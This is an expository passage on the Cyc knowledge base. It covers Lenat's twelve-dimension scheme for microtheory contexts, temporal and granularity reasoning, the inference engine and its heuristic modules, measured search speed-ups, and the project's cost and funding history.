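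Inheritance therefore answers the objection for knowledge that somebody has placed above the microtheory in question, and one microtheory can inherit from many others. In Lenat and Marcus's example, the context for Canadian professional hockey is a specialization of the contexts for hockey, Canadian sports, professional sports, the period since 1900 and the real world. A team writing a separate expert system about Canadian hockey would have had to enter the relevant parts of all five again.

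Knowledge in other branches is more of a problem. Lenat compared microtheories to the plates in a suit of armor, each small and rigid but joined to its neighbors so that the suit is strong and flexible. The difficulty is that somebody has to make each joint individually. In the first design the joints were mostly `genlMt` links. Lenat and Marcus reported that by 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and rules for deciding where a conclusion should hold when its premises come from different contexts. They gave no figures for how often those rules succeed.

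In an online discussion, Brickley (2026) responded to a description of Cyc as a "single, massive, unified knowledge base" by asking what had become of microtheories. Cyc is unified in that every microtheory uses the same language and vocabulary, and a builder can link any of them to any other. But an ordinary question draws on only a small part of the knowledge base.

The size of that part is a compromise. If every assertion had its own microtheory, assertions would almost never contradict each other, but Cyc couldn't combine them to draw conclusions. With a single microtheory, Cyc could combine any assertions, including those that conflict. Lenat wrote in 1998 that the builders were making mistakes in both directions. Some put assertions in the wrong microtheory, so Cyc gave wrong answers or failed to use assertions it already had. Others found choosing a microtheory so distracting that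 they ignored the division, and a few microtheories became enormous.

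## Describing a context by time, place and ten other dimensions

Builders who put assertions in the wrong microtheory had little to guide them beyond its name, its place in the hierarchy and perhaps an informal comment. In 1998 Lenat proposed treating a context both as a named node in a hierarchy and as a region in a space with twelve dimensions, such as time, place and level of detail. For example, a context for daytime driving in the rural America of the 1920s has the 1920s as its time, daytime as its type of time, America as its place, rural as its type of place, and driving automobiles as its topic. These five values may define the context completely, so nobody has to name it.

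Lenat compared this to chemistry, where about a hundred elements are enough to write a formula for any compound, including ones nobody has named. The alternative is to name every substance and arrange the names in a hierarchy.

### One relation with several meanings

The scheme was partly a cure for a fault in `genlMt`. Builders had used this one relation for links that meant quite different things:

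| More specific microtheory | More general microtheory | What the link meant |
|---|---|---|
| The US in the 1920s | The US in the twentieth century | "is a time slice of" |
| Human activities | Animal activities | "has more restricted actors than" |
| Newtonian physics | Naive physics | "is a more accurate theory than" |

Cyc passed assertions down all three links in the same way. That is safe for the first pair, since whatever held in the US throughout the century also held there in the 1920s. It's a reasonable default for the second pair but risky for the third. A microtheory of naive physics might contain the rule that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it, which Newton's first law contradicts. Lenat noted that an assertion moved into a context for more sophisticated people often has to be heavily rewritten and may contradict what is already there.

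Using a single relation also lost information. If two contexts are recorded as time slices, Cyc can work out from their dates whether they overlap. It can't do this from a `genlMt` link alone, which might equally mean that one theory is more accurate than another. Lenat compared this to other designers' mistake of using one "a kind of" relation where Cyc had separate relations for belonging to a collection, being a narrower collection and being a physical part. In the new scheme each dimension would get its own comparisons, such as `finer` for level of detail.

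### The twelve dimensions

| Dimension | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Absolute time | The period in which events occur, such as the 1920s |
| Type of time | A kind of period, such as "just after eating" |
| Absolute place | A particular location, such as Paris |
| Type of place | A kind of location, such as "in bed" |
| Culture | The language, religion, age group, wealth and so on of the people involved |
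| Sophistication and security | Who knows the content, who could learn it and who has permission to see it |
| Topic | What the assertions are about |
| Granularity | Which details and phenomena count, and which to ignore |
| Modality, disposition and epistemology | Who believes, wants or fears the content |
| Argument preference | How to choose between conflicting arguments |
| Justification | Whether the support is proof, observation, faith and so on |
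| "Let's" | Local names and assumptions, as in "let X be a person" |

The last row holds any domain assumptions from the earlier design that the other eleven dimensions don't cover.

To get this list, Lenat's group wrote down over a hundred candidate dimensions and kept merging the two most closely related until no two were closely related. A good dimension had to separate unrelated pieces of knowledge and help break up notoriously large microtheories such as `HumanActivitiesMt`. Cyc also had to be able to compute easily whether two of its values overlapped. Elegance, symmetry and agreement with a philosophical theory didn't count. These criteria are sensible, but Lenat gave no scores for the dimensions, so the choice rested on the group's judgment.

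The group rejected several candidate dimensions. It treated certainty, and whether a rule should run forward or backward, as tags on assertions instead. Temperature and pressure seemed to matter too rarely, so a microtheory that contains "fluorine is a gas" would still need an explicit assumption about normal physical conditions. "Anthropacity", how much of the familiar human world a context presupposes, was left out because Cyc could usually compute it. For example, if the assertions mention episodes of *I Love Lucy*, the world must be much like ours. Yet the paper's opening summary lists anthropacity as the twelfth dimension in place of "Let's", so the list may still have been changing while Lenat wrote.

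Different contexts can have the same values on all twelve dimensions. Even with only ten values per dimension, there would be a trillion possible combinations. Lenat expected the few contexts that shared a combination to form small hierarchies, linked by `genlMt` and other relations.

### Time: throughout or at some moment

A context's time can be a single point, an interval or a scattered set of times, such as every second Wednesday morning. Builders must also decide whether an assertion holds throughout that time or only at some moment in it, two senses of "true in" that Hayes distinguished.

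In Lenat's example, Fred owned a dog called Spot from 1945 to 1950. In a context for what was true throughout 1948, `(owns Fred Spot)` is true. In a context for what was true throughout the 1940s, neither that assertion nor its negation is true. In a context for what was true at some moment in the 1940s, both are true.

This last kind of context contains pairs of assertions that seem to contradict each other but were true at different moments. If Cyc reasoned as usual in such a context, it could derive anything. Lenat therefore put these contexts in a class called `NonInferrableMt`, where Cyc isn't allowed to add a conclusion merely because it follows from the assertions already there. A context for the sentences Fred has uttered belongs to the same class, because Fred may have said "A and B" without saying "B and A".

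He also separated truth from relevance. "Bill Clinton is president during 1997" is true for all time, but it didn't matter to anyone in 1900. Each period therefore has four contexts, which cover what is true throughout it, what is true at some moment in it, what is both true and relevant throughout it, and what is both true and relevant at some moment in it. Builders would normally enter assertions only in the last two. Cyc can keep true but irrelevant conclusions in the first two so that they don't slow down its searches.

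### Calculating where a conclusion holds

Cyc can use the dates of its premises to work out when a conclusion holds. Suppose that Ann works for the railway throughout 1990 to 2000, and that throughout 1995 to 2005 she travels free if she works for the railway. Cyc can then conclude that she travels free throughout 1995 to 2000.

1. Take any moment *t* from 1995 to 2000. It lies in both intervals.
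2. So *P* is true at *t*, and "*P* implies *Q*" is true at *t*.
3. So *Q* is true at *t*.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which moment you took, so *Q* holds throughout 1995 to 2000.

In general, if the intervals run from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, the conclusion holds from the later of *a* and *c* to the earlier of *b* and *d*. If the later start comes after the earlier end, the intervals don't overlap and no conclusion follows. With `genlMt` alone, somebody would have had to create a microtheory for 1995 to 2000 and link it to both of the others.

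If each premise holds only at some moment in its interval, Ann may have worked for the railway only in 1991 and the rule about free travel may have applied to her only in 2003, so it doesn't follow that she ever had free travel. Making the intervals identical doesn't help, since Ann may have left the job in 1996, three years before the railway introduced free travel.

Lenat pointed out that a fact true at some moment in one interval can be combined with a fact true throughout another, provided the second interval covers the first. If Ann worked for the railway at some moment from 1996 to 1998, and the rule held throughout 1995 to 2005, she travelled free at some moment from 1996 to 1998. If we know only that she worked there at some moment from 1990 to 2000, the conclusion doesn't follow, because that moment might have been in 1992, before the rule applied.

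Place works the same way. If *P* also holds everywhere in New York State and the rule holds everywhere in the United States, then *Q* holds everywhere in New York State from 1995 to 2000. But you can't intersect values like this on every dimension. If Ann believes *P* and Bob believes "*P* implies *Q*", it doesn't follow that anybody believes *Q*.

### How long was Billy in pain?

The interval calculation takes the dates as given, but people seldom state when a condition began or ended. Lenat's example was "Billy was in pain when he fell and sprained his ankle". Billy probably wasn't in pain a second before the fall and probably still was ten seconds after it. It's less certain that he was still in pain two hours later, and after two months he would no longer be in pain from this accident.

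The proper treatment is a curve showing the probability at each moment that Billy is in pain from the accident. It stays at zero until the fall, jumps to nearly 100%, and declines towards zero over a day or two. Lenat called this "a dangerous tarpit". The team had already spent part of the 1980s agonizing over certainty numbers, and he didn't want it to do the same with probability curves.

His compromise was a short list of shapes he called persistence distributions, including a spike, a step, a ramp, a flat line and a bell curve. A builder could join two of them end to end. Each assertion would point to one of these shapes, with rough figures for its size. Most would inherit theirs from the context, but some relations would override that default, since a person's birth date never changes and a country's leader usually takes and leaves office at a definite moment. Only a tiny fraction of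 assertions would need a curve entered by hand.

Even so, a relation isn't always enough to determine the curve. How long something stays wet depends on whether it's a buoy, a swimsuit or an object that should never get wet. The scheme also brought back numbers soon after Cyc's builders had removed them. The new numbers were at least estimates of how long a condition lasts, which can be checked, whereas the old certainty numbers had ended up as a way of ranking rules.

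The same curves would apply to space. "It's snowy in the winter" is true in New York State and for some distance beyond its borders, but it's false in Ecuador.

### Granularity: which details exist

`UnitedStatesGeographyMt` contains the assertion that the contiguous United States is spatially continuous, meaning all in one piece. But Catalina Island, off southern California, is part of the contiguous United States and isn't attached to the rest of it. Lenat's solution was to limit the microtheory to regions the size of a state or larger, so Catalina Island doesn't exist within it.

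A builder could write the restriction as a domain assumption, but a granularity value is shorter. For example,

`(mtLinearDistanceValue SleepMt (Meter .001 10))`

means that reasoning about sleep should normally consider only objects between a millimeter and ten meters long. Similar relations set a range of areas or volumes, or list the phenomena that matter, such as friction or the weather. Another sets a level in a hierarchy of parts. A microtheory for car-repair customers might mention a wheel-and-axle assembly but not the bearings inside it or the city's transportation system.

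Granularity also determines what counts as one thing. Two copies of *Moby Dick* are the same book in a context about novels and different books in a context about a library's shelves. An assertion made at one level of granularity often can't be used unchanged at another. For example, a microtheory about ferries to Catalina shouldn't inherit the assertion that the contiguous United States is in one piece. A `genlMt` link would pass that assertion on unchanged, but a recorded difference in granularity at least shows that it may need rewriting.

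### Modality: who believes it, and who wants it

This dimension combines three things. Modality is whether the content is a belief, a memory, an expectation and so on, and whose it is. Disposition is whether that person welcomes or dreads it. Epistemology is who takes it to be true, as opposed to a lie, a joke or a rumor. Lenat illustrated the first two with a murder trial. To argue self-defense, a lawyer may have to show that the defendant both believed the victim was about to kill them and dreaded it. The dread would be doubtful if the defendant had just hired the victim to do it.

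In CycL, `(believesMt AGT C)` means that agent AGT believes everything in context C. `desiresMt` and `goalsMt` do the same for desires and goals. A desire is normally for something that isn't yet true, whereas a goal can also be to keep things as they are. To express that Fred fears something, a builder would put its negation into a context of Fred's desires.

Lenat suggested expressing disbelief or skepticism the same way, by putting the negated statement into a context of the person's beliefs, although he called this only a current hypothesis. This works for disbelief but not for doubt, because someone who is unsure whether there is life on Mars doesn't believe that there is none.

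Lifting is hardest on this dimension. For example, nobody is likely to have recorded whether Count Dracula believed that Ulysses S. Grant commanded the Union army. Copying Cyc's own knowledge into the Count's beliefs would be what intelligence analysts call "mirror imaging", the assumption that others think as you do. Contexts can also nest, as in what Fred believes that Joe remembers that Sam agreed to. Lenat was reassured that most of Cyc's knowledge needs no nesting, because it consists of what Cyc itself treats as true.

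### Argument preference: which rule wins

When arguments conflict, Cyc needs rules for choosing between them, and these rules can conflict too. Suppose a novice has a short argument and an expert has a long one. "Prefer shorter arguments" favors the novice, and "prefer experts' arguments" favors the expert. Under Lenat's proposal, each context could have its own set of preferences and its own ranking of them. The set would contain two kinds of assertion. One ranks arguments:

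`(implies (shorter ?A1 ?A2) (prefer ?A1 ?A2))`

The other uses `overrides` to rank one such preference above another. A courtroom context might put expertise first, while a context for quick everyday decisions might put brevity first. One extreme setting would ignore every nonconstructive argument, meaning one that shows something exists without identifying it. An example is the argument that at least two of any 367 people must share a birthday, which doesn't identify those two people.

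Lenat had doubts about this dimension because the right preferences might depend less on the knowledge than on how it is used. In that case, they would belong to the application rather than the context.

### Why the order can matter

A list of twelve values doesn't always determine what a context means, because the order in which time and place are applied can matter. "At every moment of the 1800s, somewhere in Paris, a baby was crying" is quite likely true. "Somewhere in Paris, at every moment of the 1800s, a baby was crying" would require one spot where the crying never stopped for a hundred years.

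The order of dimensions matters only when a description mixes "throughout" with "somewhere" or "at some moment". "At every moment, everywhere in Paris" means the same as "everywhere in Paris, at every moment". A dimension may also have to appear twice. Lenat considered something that is true at every moment of the 1800s, somewhere in each capital, at some time on Christmas Eve. The time on Christmas Eve depends on the country, so a builder can't merge the two times and has to state time, then place, then time again. He added a relation, `earlierDimension`, to record the order, but expected builders would rarely need it.

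Such a context is closer to a logical formula that begins with "every" and "some" than to a region, because a region is a set of points and has no order. Comparing such a context with another is harder than comparing two intervals.

### What the scheme promised

The main promise for people entering knowledge was that they would spend less time choosing a context. Lenat imagined that they would usually copy the twelve values of a similar assertion and adjust one or two with a slider or a button. Cyc would infer many of the values from the assertion's words. For instance, an assertion that mentions an automobile probably concerns a time after people invented automobiles. Without such inferences, the scheme could easily have made things worse by requiring twelve choices instead of one.

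Lenat also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the number of contexts should be about the square root of the number of assertions. To find a similar assertion to copy, a builder looks for the right context and then for the right assertion within it. If *n* assertions are spread evenly over *k* contexts, the builder looks through up to *k* contexts and then *n*/*k* assertions, and the total is smallest when *k* is the square root of *n*. A million assertions would call for a thousand contexts, and the 2.2 million that Matuszek and colleagues reported in 2006 would call for about 1,500. In practice the assertions were spread very unevenly, which is why Lenat wanted the topic dimension to break up `HumanActivitiesMt`.

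During inference, Cyc would use each value as a filter, so that it could try the assertions most likely to matter first. People could also ask in which contexts a statement is true, instead of choosing a context first. Lenat warned that this might take a lot of computation.

### What became of it

In 1998 the scheme was partly implemented in Cyc. Lenat described the four functions for time as already there, but noted that two of the terms he used for places didn't exist yet. He also mentioned internal Cycorp documents about converting the old contexts to the new form.

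Cyc did get a time dimension. In later CycL, a builder can describe a context by an ordinary microtheory together with an interval. To record that Tony Greig was a cricketer between 1972 and 1977, the builder uses the microtheory `PeopleDataMt` and gives the time separately:

`(TimeIntervalInclusiveFn (YearFn 1972) (YearFn 1977))`

One microtheory about people can then serve for any number of periods, and nobody has to create a new one for each.

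Cyc also kept the idea of persistence, in a different form. In *Temporal Reasoning in AI systems*, Sharma (2025) described how Cyc can project facts forward in time with discrete survival functions, which give the probability that a condition has lasted at least a certain number of time steps. Events can begin or end the period in which the condition is at risk of stopping. For example, Billy's fall might begin such a period for his pain. Lenat and Marcus likewise described decay curves that events such as a divorce can interrupt, and suggested that similar projections apply to location, security and "dozens of other dimensions".

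There is less evidence for the rest. Lenat and Marcus listed contexts for places, times, cultures, activities and beliefs, which match several of the twelve dimensions, but they didn't mention the scheme itself. They reported that Cyc has functions that return contexts, such as `IntersectContexts`, so builders needn't name every combination. That fits Lenat's idea that most regions aren't worth naming. But Cycorp's glossary still defines a microtheory as a constant, a single named term, and has no entry for context dimensions. None of these accounts shows builders filling in all twelve values.

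Lenat predicted in 1998 that the twelve dimensions would speed up knowledge entry and inference, but he reported no trial of this. Twenty-five years later, Lenat and Marcus wrote that contexts make assertions shorter and reasoning within a context very efficient, but they gave no figures comparing Cyc with and without the dimensions.

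## Drawing conclusions from a divided knowledge base

The assertions visible in a microtheory determine what follows logically, but a program still has to find the proof. If ten rules could help answer each question, and each rule raises a new question, there are a million possible chains of six rules (10⁶). With five candidate rules at each step, there would be 15,625 (5⁶). Hiding irrelevant rules can therefore save a great deal of work, and microtheories hide much of the knowledge base from any one question. Cyc's builders also wrote fast programs for particular kinds of question, and rules for deciding what to try next.

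### Two versions of each assertion

People write assertions in CycL, at what Cyc's builders call the epistemological level because it concerns what the system knows. The program mostly works with other versions of the same assertions at the heuristic level, where programmers choose data structures that answer particular kinds of questions quickly. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team had separated the two levels both conceptually and in code. This lets builders enter assertions without thinking about how the program will process them, and lets programmers speed up the processing without changing the assertions.

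Lenat's example was the question "Are any ducks also elk?" A general theorem prover would suppose that something is both a duck and an elk, and then look for a contradiction. It could derive that the thing is a bird, swims, has hooves and has two parents. Each conclusion might combine with further rules to produce more conclusions, most of which wouldn't help.

A heuristic-level module, a special-purpose program for one kind of question, searches the tree of collections instead. Cyc treats biological groups as disjoint unless one falls under the other, so the module only has to check whether ducks fall under elk or elk under ducks. Neither does, so no duck is an elk.

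Often Cyc does not even need to walk the tree. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) gives the example `(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)`, which means that every dog is at least partly a physical thing. About a dozen links connect the two collections, by way of `Canine`, `Mammal`, `Animal` and others. Cyc computes in advance which collections such chains connect and stores the result, so it can check the statement with one look-up.

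The table takes extra memory. Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016), in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, counted 365,593 collections and 986,965 `genls` facts in Cyc. If each collection had fifty broader ones above it, the table would need about 18 million entries, which would easily fit in memory.

Microtheories complicate this shortcut. Each `genls` assertion belongs to a microtheory, so a chain of links holds only where every link is visible, and the same look-up may have to give different answers in two microtheories. A plain list of connected pairs would be wrong, because the program must also keep track of which microtheories each chain depends on.

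### One question from start to finish

In the Dracula example, a user asks in `QuizMt` whether the Count needs sleep, written as `(needs CountDracula Sleep)`. The procedure below applies Lenat and Marcus's description of the engine to the example's simplified microtheories.

1. **Restrict the search.** Cyc works out which microtheories are visible from `QuizMt` and ignores the rest. `RealWorldMt` drops out here, along with its denial of vampires.
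2. **Try the modules.** Cyc checks which heuristic-level modules could handle the question and runs the most efficient one that can make progress. A module that looks up stored facts finds nothing about the Count and sleep.
3. **Work backward through a rule.** `PeopleMt` has the rule that people need sleep, so the question becomes "Is the Count a person?"
4. **Try the modules again.** The Count is a nobleman, and the stored table connects noblemen to people. The module answers yes without using the rule in `BaseKB` that links `isa` to `genls`.
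5. **Stop.** Cyc has an argument for "yes", which it can weigh against any argument for "no".

Any of these steps can fail. In the original design, Cyc would then pass the problem to a general theorem prover as a last resort. Each application also sets a limit, such as the longest acceptable pause in a conversation. Modules estimate how long they will take, and Cyc doesn't start those that would take too long and interrupts those that overrun. When the limit is reached, Cyc suspends the work and answers "unknown".

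Cyc had 20 heuristic-level modules in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Some are very general, such as the one for transitive relations, which can determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored chain of locations. Others solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

According to Lenat and Marcus, the team often wrote a new module when Cyc answered a client's questions correctly but took too long. The team showed Cyc's step-by-step argument to people who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning. For chemical equations, they used a special notation that makes balancing a simple procedure.

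### Why the builders gave up completeness

A proof procedure is complete if it eventually finds a proof of everything that follows from its premises. First-order logic has complete procedures, but they can take too long to be practical. CycL also uses full higher-order logic, which can make general statements about relations and about other statements, and which has no complete procedure.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate general deduction by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. They supply six common-sense rules, including that people love their children, that a loved one's significant achievement makes you happy and that happy people smile. The prover assumes that the person isn't smiling, then combines statements two at a time, adding each conclusion to the pool, until it reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps.

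This problem starts with eight statements (the six rules, the situation and the assumption), which make 28 pairs. Sharma and colleagues counted 21.7 million assertions in Cyc, which make about 235 trillion pairs. A prover can skip most pairs because their statements have nothing in common, but each new conclusion adds another statement to pair with the others.

Designers who want complete and reasonably fast reasoning usually restrict what the language can express. A knowledge graph, for example, stores only simple links between pairs of things. Cyc's early frames were a compromise of this kind. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team eventually gave up completeness to get both an expressive language and efficient reasoning. In his 2023 paper with Marcus, he wrote that the team had fallen into a trap early on by assuming that Cyc would need only one representation of its knowledge. That assumption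 had committed them to looking for a fast general algorithm for higher-order logic, which probably doesn't exist.

The team later turned off the general prover itself, quietly, about ten years before the 2023 paper. Lenat explained in a footnote to that paper that over a million questions in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that the records showed the same pattern going back decades. The only effect he reported from turning it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc still reasons backward through rules, as in step 3 above, but it no longer has a method that would in principle apply to every question.

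Giving up completeness makes "unknown" ambiguous for users. The knowledge base may lack a premise, or contain it in a microtheory that isn't visible. The premises may all be visible but no module can combine them, or the search may have run out of time. Someone asking whether two drugs interact would want to know which of these had happened.

### Shortcuts written for a deadline

An anonymous former employee who spent a few years at Cycorp, and who posts on the discussion site Hacker News as catpolice, has recalled how this worked from the inside. They credited the company with real advances in the design of its inference engine, which they attributed to treating reasoning as an engineering problem and settling for getting an answer most of the time.

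They also recalled that much of what Cyc produced for clients came from hand-written algorithms, placed either in the engine or in the knowledge base. Lenat would expect Cyc to derive an answer from general principles and be confused when this proved hard. Programmers with a demonstration the next day would write code that produced the answer, without telling him. As a result, catpolice said, Lenat credited Cyc with working out general solutions when a programmer had coded the answers by hand. The code also contained whole systems that did much the same thing, written twenty years apart, with no indication of which still worked.

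This is partly the method that Lenat and Marcus describe with approval, since every heuristic-level module is a hand-written shortcut. But some shortcuts apply much more widely than others. The module for transitive relations helps with questions about animals, places and company structures, while code written for one demonstration may never run again. The number of modules, 1,100, therefore doesn't show how much general reasoning ability Cyc gained.

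### Deciding what to try next

Lenat distinguished efficient searches from sensible ones. A search is efficient if it uses little computing time, and sensible if a person who interrupted it at random would find it working on something relevant. If Cyc is asked whether Iran might use biological weapons against Iraq, and is found trying to establish whether Nelson Mandela is a piece of lawn furniture, its search isn't sensible, even if it is fast. More exactly, Lenat measured sensibility by how many of the smaller questions a search raises turn out to have answers and to belong in the final proof.

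Cyc has rules about how to search, which help it choose the next question, the approach and the resources to use, including emails to people. Cycorp estimated in 2021 that modules working on the problem take 90% of the time. Another 9% goes to rules that consider a change of tactics, such as trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it, and 1% to rules that consider a different overall strategy. These round figures look more like an illustration than a measurement.

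Sharma and colleagues describe the choice of the next question more exactly. Several scoring functions rate each open question *s*, and each function has a weight. The total score is

*w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*s*)

and Cyc works next on the question with the highest total. One function might favor questions near the start of the search, for example, so that Cyc doesn't follow a single chain of rules forever. A low score only delays a question. A microtheory that isn't visible removes its rules altogether.

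### What the division contributes

Lenat treated the division into microtheories as advice about searching. A builder who puts two rules in the same microtheory is in effect predicting that they will be useful together. The engine can use this prediction without running extra rules about relevance, which would themselves take time. Cycorp adds that, for some kinds of problem, people can also tell Cyc which microtheories it must consult and which it can ignore.

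A cruder way to narrow the search is to remove part of the knowledge base. Cycorp says in its overview that every application can access all of Cyc except other customers' proprietary knowledge. But catpolice recalled that customers received project-specific branches of the knowledge base and that Cycorp used different subsets for different purposes. The two accounts may describe different periods or projects.

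Shorter rules are quicker to reason with as well as to write. If the umbrella rule spelled out its two dozen hidden conditions, Cyc would have to establish each of them whenever it used the rule, and any of them could require a long search. When the conditions are domain assumptions, Cyc only has to establish that it's raining.

Some figures from Sharma and colleagues suggest how much this might matter. They measured how often the questions that arose during searches had answers, according to the number of conditions each contained:

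| Conditions in the question | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0.3% |

Shortening a rule wouldn't necessarily raise its success rate this much. A question with a single condition is often the last step of a proof that is already going well, so some of the gap comes from where these questions occur in the search. But the table shows that Cyc rarely succeeds on long combinations of conditions, which is what unshortened rules would produce.

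Keeping contradictory assertions apart also saves time because Cyc has fewer conflicting arguments to compare. Cycorp describes nearby contexts as mostly consistent. When a long search reaches remote contexts and finds a contradiction, Cyc treats it as a sign to stop reasoning in that direction.

Splitting reasoning across contexts saves the most work when a problem divides neatly. Lenat's example was the television series *Law & Order*, in which the first half of each episode is a police investigation and the second half is a trial. A few facts matter in both, such as the victim, the defendant, the weapon and the evidence the police found. A program could do most of its reasoning about the investigation in one context and about the trial in another, importing only those facts. If nearly every step of the trial needed something new from the investigation, the work of importing it would cancel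 the benefit.

### How finely to divide

The size of microtheories affects speed as well as consistency. With one huge microtheory, Cyc would have to search every assertion at every step of an inference, while very small ones would require it to import assertions from other microtheories each time.

Lenat's square-root rule for the number of microtheories doesn't establish how many are best for reasoning, because he based it on the work of entering knowledge. For reasoning, he suggested contexts of a manageable size and gave 1,000 assertions as an example. At a million assertions, roughly Cyc's size when he was writing, both suggestions give 1,000 microtheories of 1,000 assertions. They differ for a larger knowledge base. With the 21.7 million assertions that Sharma and colleagues counted, the square-root rule gives about 4,700 microtheories of 4,700 assertions each, while a fixed size of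 1,000 gives 21,700 microtheories. The roughly 10,000 named contexts that Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 fall between these two numbers.

Neither suggestion accounts for inheritance. The size of a search depends on all the assertions visible from the microtheory where somebody asks the question, including those inherited from the microtheories above it. If every microtheory had 1,000 assertions and a question went to one with thirty others above it, Cyc would have 31,000 assertions to consider. Moving 10,000 assertions up into `BaseKB` would add up to 10,000 to every search, however many microtheories there were below. Foxvog's objection to Cycorp moving many assertions into `BaseKB` was about truth, but the moves would also slow searches.

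### Learning which rules to try

The most detailed published measurements of Cyc's reasoning speed come from the 2016 study by Sharma and Goolsbey of Cycorp and Witbrock of Lucid AI. They started from the problem that Cyc often tried rules from the wrong subject. For example, to find out which events form part of a birthday party, Cyc could try a rule about molecules absorbing light, because that rule concludes that one event is part of another.

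The researchers' first remedy was to learn from each rule's successes. They asked Cyc for cases that satisfied a rule's conditions and looked for what the cases had in common. One rule about location had worked in about 1,900 cases, including the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and Angel Stadium in Anaheim. From these the program derived a simple test that passes functioning things on the ground, political units such as cities, and geographical regions. A question about what is inside a particular leaf cell fails this test, so Cyc would try the rule late. The researchers built 18,383 such tests as decision trees.

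Their second remedy was to predict how many answers an open question would have. They ran a large sample of the questions that Cycorp staff had stored in Cyc, took 40% of the smaller questions that arose, and recorded 46 quantities for each, such as its depth in the search and its number of conditions. This gave 2.5 million data points. A linear formula fitted to them accounted for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of answers, and a formula using only ten of the quantities did about as well. One of the most useful quantities was an estimate of how large the search beyond the question would be, made by following a random path onward from it.

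The researchers then compared both remedies with Cyc's existing scoring functions on 3,748 stored questions, with a limit of five minutes per question. Staff had written the questions for real projects and for testing Cyc. The researchers left out easy questions that needed no reasoning through rules.

| Subject | Questions | Answered before | Answered after | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
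| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

Sharma and colleagues put the average speed-up at a factor of 14. Most of it came from fewer questions running out of time. In the biology set, about 614 questions went unanswered before the change, and at five minutes each they would account for 51 of the 55 hours. A longer time limit would therefore have changed the factor. Each remedy also helped by itself. On the third set, the share of questions answered rose from 26% to 81% with the decision trees and to 86% with the prediction formula.

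The "before" columns show that without this help, more than thirty years into the project, the engine failed to answer more than half of these questions within five minutes, even though Cyc's own staff had written them. The later success rates are impressive, but the test questions came from the same stored collection as the training data, so they don't show how often Cyc could answer questions from people outside the project.

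The birthday party example is also evidence against the division into microtheories, at least as it stood in 2016. Rules about photons have little to do with rules about parties, and a well-chosen set of microtheories should have kept them apart. Either the division was too coarse, or people asked many of the questions in microtheories that inherited from many others. Sharma and colleagues traced such false starts to a mismatch between the question and a rule's implicit context. Their decision trees recovered some of that context from the rule's record, whereas Lenat had expected people to state it.

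### The missing comparison

In 2005, researchers translated about 90% of Cyc's ontology into first-order logic and ran three general theorem provers, Vampire, SPASS and E, on the result. They concluded that higher-order logic wasn't essential for representing the knowledge but made reasoning more efficient. They counted both Cyc's system of contexts and its ability to make general statements about relations among its higher-order features, so their conclusion applies to those features as a group.

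Neither experiment isolates the effect of microtheories. Lenat claimed in 1998 that a huge knowledge-based system would not have existed without contexts, but he based this on the experience of building Cyc and gave no timings.

The obvious test would be to ask the same questions twice with the same time limit, once in a suitable microtheory and once in a place from which everything is visible, such as OpenCyc's `EverythingPSC`. The second run would have more premises to reason from, and some would contradict each other. An engine that can prove anything might return answers very quickly, so a tester would have to check how many were correct.

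## What it cost to write the knowledge by hand

By the usual account, Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. The first plan allowed 150 person-years. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues estimated that one person could encode a paragraph in about a day. Most of the 30,000 articles in their desk encyclopedia had only one paragraph, so encoding them all would take about 30,000 working days, or 120 person-years. With a margin for error, they estimated that a staff of 20 could finish by about 1993.

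The estimate soon grew. According to one later account, Lenat said in 1986 that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The higher effort figure of 2,000 person-years was about right, but the number of rules was too low by a factor of fifty or more.

### Who paid

At a May 2018 meeting of people who had built expert systems in the 1980s, Lenat said that Cyc received $40 million to $50 million during its ten years at MCC and about $150 million after that (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). In another session, whose transcript has the same title (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018), he explained that about twenty large companies each paid MCC $2 million to $3 million a year. That gave MCC $40 million to $50 million a year for all its research, so Cyc got roughly a tenth.

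From about 1996 to 2011, most of Cycorp's money came from US government contracts, many of them with defense and intelligence agencies. Companies then became its main customers. Lenat avoided outside investment and kept about 90% of the shares.

The $200 million overstates what the common-sense knowledge cost, because contract work also paid for the inference engine, customers' applications and the running of the company. Lenat replied to this kind of worry that Cycorp chose contracts that forced it to write reusable knowledge. For instance, work for the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, required the rule that pressure builds up upstream of a pinch in a fluid-filled pipe. Cyc can use the same rule for oil wells.

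In 2018 Cycorp had 65 employees, almost all with doctorates, most of them in philosophy. Lenat said that philosophers cost less to hire and keep than computer scientists and were easier to train, because they had already studied the kind of logic that CycL uses. Sixty-five people working for 24 years would contribute about 1,560 person-years, and a few dozen people at MCC for ten years would add several hundred, so the total of 2,000 is plausible.

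### The figures, year by year

Nearly all the published figures come from Lenat or Cycorp, sometimes through journalists. In 2002, Stanford Magazine reported the cost to date, and a 2016 profile of Lenat, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, gave the number of rules. Blank cells mean the source gave no figure.

| Date | Assertions | Concepts | Microtheories | Person-years | Money | Source |
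|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | | | | 150 (plan) | | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1989 | 100,000 "rules" | | hundreds | | | Lenat, writing in 1998 |
| about 1990 | 1 million | 50,000 | | | | the builders' own reports |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100,000 | hundreds | 100 | $40–50 million | Lenat, writing in 1995; money from the Computer History Museum |
| 1996 | | | over 500 | | | Yuret |
| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | | | 600 | $60 million | press reports; effort and money from Stanford Magazine |
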